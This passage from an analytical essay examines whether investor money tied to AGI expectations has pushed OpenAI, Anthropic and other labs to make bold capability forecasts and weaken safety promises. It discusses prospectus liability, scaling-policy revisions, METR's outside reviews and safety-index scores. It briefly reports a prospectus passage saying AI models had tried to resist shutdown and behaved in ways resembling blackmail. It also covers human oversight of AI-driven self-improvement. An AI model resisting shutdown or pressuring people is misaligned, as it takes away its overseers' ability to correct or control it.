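To win a lawsuit under the main anti-fraud rule, shareholders must show that the company made a misleading statement about something important, that it knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the deception caused their loss. If Anthropic had announced its November delay honestly and its shares had dropped 15%, shareholders would have had no claim based on the drop alone.

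The rules are stricter for a prospectus, because buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 and sold at the low of $73.85 lost $9.15 a share. If every share in the public offering had lost that much because of a false statement in the prospectus, the damages would have been about $10 billion. But Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had postponed pretraining and that safety measures might slow it down, so a claim that it hid this risk would be weak.

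A lab could face a stronger claim for exaggerating its caution. If it told investors that it never released a model before completing certain safety tests, then released one early and lost much of its value after an accident, shareholders could argue that the statement had misled them. This risk gives labs a financial reason to keep specific safety promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises vague.

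## Whether fundraising rewards claims about capability

Labs also have a financial reason to exaggerate what their future models will do. Investors cannot inspect a model that a lab has not yet trained, so they rely on demonstrations, benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and the lab's own forecasts. Demonstrations and scores show what a lab can do today, so investors who are paying for AGI depend more on forecasts, which a lab can make with almost no effort or expense.

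### How a forecast raises money

Suppose the AGI prize will be worth $40 trillion when somebody wins it, and investors want a return of 15% a year. If they expect AGI in ten years, the prize is worth about $10 trillion today. If a lab persuades them that AGI is five years away, the prize is worth about $20 trillion today. The AGI-premised part of the lab's valuation doubles, even though its chance of winning is the same.

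A lab's claim about its chance of winning can also become true because investors believe it. Suppose four labs each have $50 billion for compute, and a lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, or 25%. One lab tells investors that its chance is 35%. If they believe it and invest another $30 billion, the lab has $80 billion out of $230 billion, and its chance rises to about 35%. If they doubt the claim and don't invest, its chance stays at 25%, so their doubt also proves correct.

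Its rivals have a reason to respond, because investors may take silence for weakness. If they make similar claims and each raise $30 billion, every lab is back at 25%. But the four labs now have 60% more money for compute and will probably reach AGI sooner. They may also have promised dates they privately doubt, and a later delay for safety would then look like a missed target.

Money can't make every claim come true, since more compute will not produce AGI in five years if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had. Labs also don't always need public claims to raise money. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold without a product or a published benchmark score. Its investors probably relied on Ilya Sutskever's record as a researcher and on whatever he told them in private.

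### What labs have told investors

In May 2019, two months after OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, Sam Altman said the lab had no idea how it would earn revenue. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make them a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

Anthropic reportedly told investors in its 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch's report that the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months.

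An investor who believed Anthropic's pitch had to invest before seeing which lab did well, because by then the race would be over. By the end of October 2023, Amazon and Google had together agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic. The pitch may have helped, but ChatGPT's success had already made investors keen to fund OpenAI's rivals.

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he warned that it might "totally fail". He announced these goals alongside the company's $1.4 trillion compute plans. An automated researcher would help justify spending on that scale, because it could speed up the development of every later model.

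Labs can also raise investors' estimates of how much AI could earn. In August 2026 the press reported that Anthropic was expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion of potential revenue, a figure Karpf accused the company of "boasting about". This is the total addressable market, or everything customers might spend on such products from any seller. It equals about a quarter of the world's annual economic output, so it makes sense only if AI can do much of the work people are now paid to do.

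A market that large can make a high valuation look modest. Capturing only 1% of it would give Anthropic $300 billion in annual revenue. That would justify a valuation of $2.25 trillion at the 7.5 times revenue used in the first section, slightly more than Anthropic's fully diluted value on 3 December. With a $10 trillion market, the same 1% would justify only $750 billion. Investors could therefore overpay because the market was overestimated, even if Anthropic judged its own share correctly.

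### How earlier claims turned out

Some of the labs' forecasts were too cautious, while others were late or wrong.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | About $3.7 billion |
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI probably smarter than the smartest person in 2025 | Not in 2025 |
| Anthropic, February 2025: in its best case, revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027 | $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
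| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | At Anthropic, about 80% in June 2026 and over 90% in September |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said that month that it had met the goal |

The revenue forecasts come from press reports of what the companies told investors. The figure for Anthropic's 2026 revenue comes from a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that pace, the company passed its best-case forecast for 2027 more than a year early, so critics who dismissed these forecasts as hype were wrong, at least about Anthropic.

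Amodei was right about the direction of programming but too optimistic about the date. The blog rentierdigital reports that AI wrote 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, and the company put the share above 90% in its prospectus. Anthropic reached his figure about a year late, and it probably uses AI more heavily than most companies. Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction was already true inside Anthropic. He may have been counting differently, but the later 80% figure suggests he overstated the share.

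Musk's company xAI raised $6 billion the month after he made his forecast, which proved wrong. By the time anyone could check the forecast, xAI had spent much of the money on computing capacity. Investors can punish a lab for a missed forecast only when it next needs their money, and they may not do so if its models have improved a lot in the meantime.

The most important claim in Anthropic's 2023 deck, that the companies training the best 2025/26 models would be too far ahead for "anyone" to catch up, is still hard to judge. If "anyone" meant newcomers, the claim looks fairly accurate, since the companies with the best models in 2025 still lead the field. But it looks weak so far if it meant that one lab would pull away from the rest, because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other and Chinese labs are only months behind.

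Newcomer reported another forecast from the deck, that within three years Anthropic could provide a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world". Many people now use chatbots in these ways, but Claude is not available to everyone, since Anthropic does not offer it in China. The deck included no standard for judging whether Claude is a good therapist.

OpenAI's research intern has the same problem, because OpenAI both set the goal and judged that it had met it. The company will face a harder test in March 2028. A system that can replace a researcher should noticeably change how fast OpenAI improves its models and how many researchers it needs.

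### Self-improvement as an investment case

Mowshowitz writes, in his own summary of the prospectus, that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The passages that other writers quote from the filing support a narrower claim.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) also concludes from the filing that new models seem to drive the company's growth. Mowshowitz's conclusion is reasonable, because if AI speeds up research, a lab that refuses to use it will probably fall behind. But a lab can use AI to speed up its research without letting AI run that research.

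凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it does not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. Anthropic is therefore offering investors faster research under human control. It is unclear how much control people would keep, since Anthropic also warned that it might lose sight of some of its own processes.

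Anthropic's claims about this acceleration grew stronger during the offering. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

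Investors had little way to check this. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR, the outside evaluator, had seen an unredacted version of the company's August risk report but could not publish the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

METR's work still suggests that Anthropic did not invent the claim to sell shares. METR calculated that figures in the private report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of double. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR also thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its public report.

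Anthropic also did little to publicise the news. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom. Meeting the threshold also brings extra work under Anthropic's safety policy, such as recording critical development activity. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) notes that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had previously set. But the company had also just published strong third-quarter sales, so the price does not show that investors paid more because of the threshold.

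### Whether warnings are advertising

Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means making its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeated the charge in June. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later, it warned in an essay that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also supported a pause in AI development, but only if several leading labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

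An investor could read the essay as a sign that Anthropic was close to something enormously valuable. Anthropic would also give up nothing under the proposed pause unless its rivals joined in. Scientific American reported that the warning had not convinced critics. In May, Axios had described an earlier Anthropic announcement about self-improvement as partly a positioning play, and quoted co-founder Jack Clark's reply that the motivation "has always been: Tell the whole story".

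The essay's timing is weak evidence that it was meant to advertise Anthropic's shares. Investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the public could not buy its shares until November. US law also restricts publicity meant to increase interest in shares before an offering, so using an essay as an advertisement would have carried some legal risk. Anthropic's founders had warned about dangerous AI for years before they had shares to sell to the public.

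Some of Anthropic's critics don't think it exaggerates; they take AI's danger seriously and object to Anthropic's building the technology anyway. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among others, accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors while racing to build self-improving AI. The day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) made a similar charge.

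The prospectus is a better test than the timing. If Anthropic talked about catastrophe mainly to attract investors, it should have done so most forcefully in the document it used to sell shares. Anthropic did warn there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that it acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization". *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) quotes another passage saying that models, including Anthropic's own, had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

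These warnings are very unusual for a prospectus, but they are milder than Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. That counts against the claim that Anthropic uses warnings of doom as marketing, though lawyers may have toned down language the founders wanted to keep.

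Anthropic was less restrained about the benefits. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the founders' letter in the prospectus, which suggests AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The founders also wrote that preventing AI's harms is "to some degree in tension" with a for-profit company's incentives. An investor who read the whole prospectus would have found both a promise of enormous gains and a warning that Anthropic might not maximise profits in pursuing them.

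A prospectus also describes danger mainly as a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the harm to everyone else. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over an omission. Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The length of the warnings is therefore poor evidence of either honesty or marketing.

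### What liability changes

Fraud law covers private fundraising too. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers abroad were making them by hand. But that case concerned a product that already existed, and it is much harder to prove that somebody lied about what AI will do in five years.

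A forecast in a prospectus carries more legal risk, partly because buyers need not prove intent. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies from shareholder lawsuits if they come with clear warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had an unusually strong reason to be careful in its prospectus. Now that it is listed, it can claim that protection for forecasts in later reports and speeches, so the pressure to be careful may have been strongest before the listing.

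Even in a prospectus, a company has wide latitude to make claims it presents as opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. Anthropic introduced its hopes for medicine with "we believe", so shareholders would have no claim merely because AI never cured cancer. They would have a stronger case if Anthropic had given false figures for its research speed-up or hidden internal forecasts that contradicted its public ones.

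The Securities and Exchange Commission also does not check whether the forecasts are realistic. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus, as the rules require, that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Liability probably discourages invented test results and sales figures more than it does optimistic dates for AGI.

### Research on claims and money

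Studies of other companies show that investors reward fashionable labels. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found that shares of companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999 rose about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement of the change, whether or not the company did much business online. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40% of them. It also found that start-ups labelled as AI companies raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology start-ups.

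Investors in a frontier lab know that it really builds AI, and they can spend months examining it before they invest billions. They are also paying for that lab's prospects, which a label doesn't describe. To test whether AGI forecasts help labs raise money, a researcher would have to compare labs with equally good models and different forecasts. There are only a few such labs, and they often announce bold forecasts and better models at about the same time. Anthropic in 2023 and xAI in 2024 both raised money after making bold claims, but these cases don't show how much they would have raised without the claims.

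## How safety commitments have fared as labs raised money

OpenAI and Anthropic made many of their main safety promises when they were worth far less, and both have since weakened some of them. Most were voluntary, so a lab could change its own promises by publishing a new version.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI had no shareholders when it published its charter in April 2018. In the charter, it warned against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

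OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It left this promise in the charter as it raised money, but has never acted on it. Anthropic calls itself safety-focused and expects very powerful AI soon, yet OpenAI still competes with it. It would be hard to show that OpenAI has broken its word, because OpenAI decides which rivals qualify and how close they are to AGI.

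In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit, and expected to set lower caps for later investors.

Investors paying for AGI have good reason to dislike a cap on their returns. Suppose one pays $10 billion for 2% of a lab that has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $10 trillion to the lab's owners. Without a cap, the investor gets $200 billion if the lab wins, so the stake is worth $20 billion on average. A cap of ten times the investment cuts the payout to $100 billion and the stake's average value to $10 billion, which is only what the investor paid.

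OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, after investors had made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring. According to press reports, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion investment that SoftBank led in March 2025 could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Sam Altman later said that the cap made sense when one lab might dominate AGI but not when there were many strong competitors. Removing the cap made winning the race more valuable to OpenAI's owners, although the cap had never limited the company's speed.

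In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise covered only computing capacity OpenAI had already secured, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. If total capacity tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

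Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to this amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

OpenAI also loosened its rules for releasing models. In December 2023 it said it would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced that rule with a more flexible one and added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

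That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's main safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

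Automated tests may find as much in a week as people once found in a month, so shorter testing is not always worse. But some dangers take time to find no matter how fast the tests run, because testers have to think of new ways to misuse a model.

OpenAI could also use employees' shares to discourage criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage the company. The higher OpenAI's valuation, the more they stood to lose by criticising it. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from these agreements.

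### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said in a passage quoted by PC Gamer that the rules required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels".

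The table compares each version with nearby fundraising. The changes come from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Weaker | Stronger | Nearby fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | First version | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion six days later |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full risk tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Amazon adds $4 billion five weeks later |
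| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | $3.5 billion round four weeks earlier |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | None | None within two months |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | $30 billion round 12 days earlier |
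| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | No clear weakening | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | $65 billion round in May |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Draft prospectus five weeks earlier |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger was widespread misuse of the model, and that the few insiders able to steal it added little risk. That may be right, but changing the standard so soon before applying it invites suspicion.

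Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

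Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. And one company would find it very hard to provide some of the protections it might need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as Firstpost reported.

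Anthropic's policy had always allowed for some exception. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception had therefore widened from emergencies to ordinary competition more than a year before Anthropic dropped the promise. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 closely resembles Anthropic's October 2024 version.

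But outsiders had taken the promise seriously, partly because Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless.

### What the current policy requires

Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

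- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

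Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April, it added a sentence to make clear that it remains free to pause.

Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, so these conditions now matter. Neither appears to require a delay, because OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a significant lead, and nobody has shown that every competitor is containing the risk.

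Anthropic has promised to delay alone only if it has a large lead. A lab far ahead gives up little by waiting, so the promise applies when it is easiest to keep and investors have the least reason to object. If Anthropic instead continues because rivals would create the danger anyway, and that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

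### Whether Safe Superintelligence has changed its plan

Safe Superintelligence had still released nothing by mid-November 2026, so in practice it had kept to its plan to do nothing else before superintelligence.

In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever gave two reasons for softening the plan: superintelligence might take a long time, and people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He spoke seven months after one large investment and eight months before the next. The only report of investors pressing him for a product came after both investments.

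### Outside judgements in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

METR reviewed the misalignment part of that report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

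METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. However, if the models' limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, and investors are paying Anthropic to improve them.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Withholding it could slow the race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

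Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible. The prospect of losing shares might also lead other worried employees to delay leaving, or never leave.

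Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. One was Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself had not responded by the next day. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His account supports the view that rivalry weakens safety work, but it does not show whether investors are to blame.

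The MisAnthropic Statement followed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of promoting recursive self-improvement to investors while warning about it, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Signatories ranged from safety researchers to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

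The charge about the promise to pause is accurate. But the statement singles out Anthropic, even though OpenAI had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Some people behind the statement also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin, a signatory, co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised it.

Twelve days later, in the essay that announced the training delay, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy and called for limits on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any lab uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own, so what it will do alone again differs from what it recommends for everyone.

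### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic has kept some promises that cost it business. It had barred customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the US military demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the military labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

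OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. It accepted use for lawful purposes but said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost business to a rival by refusing, much as a lab would if it paused alone.

Anthropic announced the new scaling policy in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms. A company simply giving way to financial pressure would probably have accepted those terms too. But Anthropic risked less by refusing them than it would have by pausing for a long time. The refusal did not slow its research, and the lost contract was tiny compared with its valuation, much of which a long pause could have threatened.

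Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, as its policy required, and later said the cost was reasonable. It now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI accepted new safety duties to the attorneys general in 2025. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that both labs reported slowing some training this autumn to improve safety, although no written promise seems to have required it.

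### Whether money weakened the promises

The table sets out the possible causes of each change.

| Change | Company's reason | Sign of investor pressure | Explanation unrelated to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes its cap on returns | Investors wanted ordinary shares, and several labs might build AGI | Strong: some funding depended on it | The old structure was complicated |
| OpenAI gives its alignment team less compute than promised | No detailed public reason | None reported | Sutskever lost influence after voting to dismiss Altman |
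| OpenAI allows itself to respond to riskier rivals | A rival's release could change the overall risk | Only timing: two weeks after a $40 billion round | Anthropic already had a similar clause |
| OpenAI tests models for less time | Automated tests are more efficient | None reported, though testers blamed competition | Better testing tools |
| Anthropic stops promising to pause alone | Competition, weak regulation and unclear tests | Only timing: 12 days after a $30 billion round | One lab's pause might not reduce the overall risk |
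| Safe Superintelligence considers releasing AI in stages | People need to see powerful AI | One unsourced report, nine months later | Sutskever changed his mind about what is safe |

The timing is weak evidence because these companies raise money so often. Anthropic announced at least ten large investments or share sales between September 2023 and November 2026, about one every four months. If they had been evenly spaced, every date in that period would have been within about two months of one. Even a policy revised on a random date would usually appear close to a funding round.

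The labs' models also became more capable as the labs' valuations rose. A promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability is easy to keep while that level is years away. Anthropic rewrote its policy just as its models approached the thresholds, when any lab would have the most reason to reconsider, regardless of how it was funded.

Anthropic's higher valuation still made delay more expensive. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a six-month delay would have cost its owners about $600 million in 2023, when the company was worth $4 billion. At $1.4 trillion, the same delay would cost them $219 billion. Both losses are about 16% of the company's value, so a founder who thinks in percentages would find the promise no harder to keep. But in 2026 the company also had thousands of employees with shares and far larger bills for computing capacity.

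Labs and their critics most often cite competition as the reason for weakened safety commitments. Investors are partly responsible for that competition because they funded several labs at the frontier. But competition can also weaken commitments at companies that do not need outside investors. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, citing global competition for AI leadership.

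The labs mostly weakened promises that could slow them down, such as promises to pause, test for longer or give safety researchers more compute. They were more willing to keep limits on what customers may do and to publish more about risks. An investor betting that a lab will reach AGI first would favor these choices, but so would a founder who feared losing to a careless rival.

The evidence directly links capital to a weaker promise only for OpenAI's cap on returns, where investors wrote the demand for that change into their terms. Money probably contributed to the other changes by funding stronger rivals and giving labs more to lose from delay. Board papers or investor contracts might show a more direct link, but the labs have not published them.

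## Whether money speeds the race: comparing labs with different funding

If AGI-premised valuations make labs race, the labs that depend most on those valuations should move fastest and take the least care. A rough test is possible because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors, while Google and Meta do not.

### Speed and safety at eight labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including how they test for dangerous capabilities and how much they publish. Seven outside experts graded each company in these areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

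The table lists these scores alongside each lab's releases and distance from the frontier. The last column gives each lab's grade for sharing information, the area closest to safety reporting.

| Lab | Who pays | Releases and distance from the frontier in 2026 | Safety score | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | Fable 5 in June; among the leaders | 2.66 | B+ |
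| OpenAI | Investors and customers | GPT-5.6 in July and two GPT-6 models by the end of September; among the leaders | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses | Only smaller models from March to late September, then four Gemini 4 models in five weeks; back in the top three | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | Advertising | Ahead of Google in August, behind it by the end of September | 1.32 | D+ |
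| xAI | SpaceX, which bought it this year | Ahead of Google in August, behind it by the end of September | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | At first, a Chinese hedge fund | Months behind the American leaders | 0.47 | D− |
| Moonshot | Investors, including Alibaba | Months behind the American leaders | Not graded | Not graded |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Nothing released | Not graded | Not graded |

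OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on AGI-premised capital, yet they have the two highest safety scores. This does not show that the capital is harmless, because both labs may have cared more about safety than their rivals from the start. Anthropic's founders set out to build a safety-focused lab, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. Both could have become less careful since then and still score higher than their rivals.

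Grouping the graded companies by funding is also inconclusive, because there are so few that a single one can change the result. Google, Meta and Alibaba, which fund AI from their other businesses, average 1.40. Anthropic, OpenAI, the French lab Mistral and the Chinese lab Z.ai, which all raised money from outside investors, average 1.54, or 1.94 without Mistral, which scored 0.33.

Comparing each lab's score with its own earlier score avoids some of these problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Over the next six months, Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI $122 billion, but their scores fell by only 0.01 and 0.03, while Google's fell by 0.07. These changes are too small to mean much, especially because the institute added two indicators, but they are not evidence that record fundraising made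 the two labs less careful than Google.

Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 after it published a more detailed safety framework, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both companies have a rich parent company or a profitable business to support them, so their leaders' attitudes to safety probably explain more of the difference than their funding does.

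The index also records that Google and Meta, which do not rely on outside investors, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

The scores partly reflect a company's relations with the institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. This may be because transparent companies are more careful, or because answering helps a company's grade. The highest overall grade was a C+, so a lab could lead the ranking and still be racing.

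Counting releases is an even rougher way to measure racing. Safe Superintelligence, whose valuation depends entirely on the AGI premise, has released nothing but could be working as fast as possible in private. Other labs can release several versions of similar models. According to Sina's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, said each Gemini generation takes at least a year of research, during which the company may release six models.

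### Why Google's speed does not settle the question

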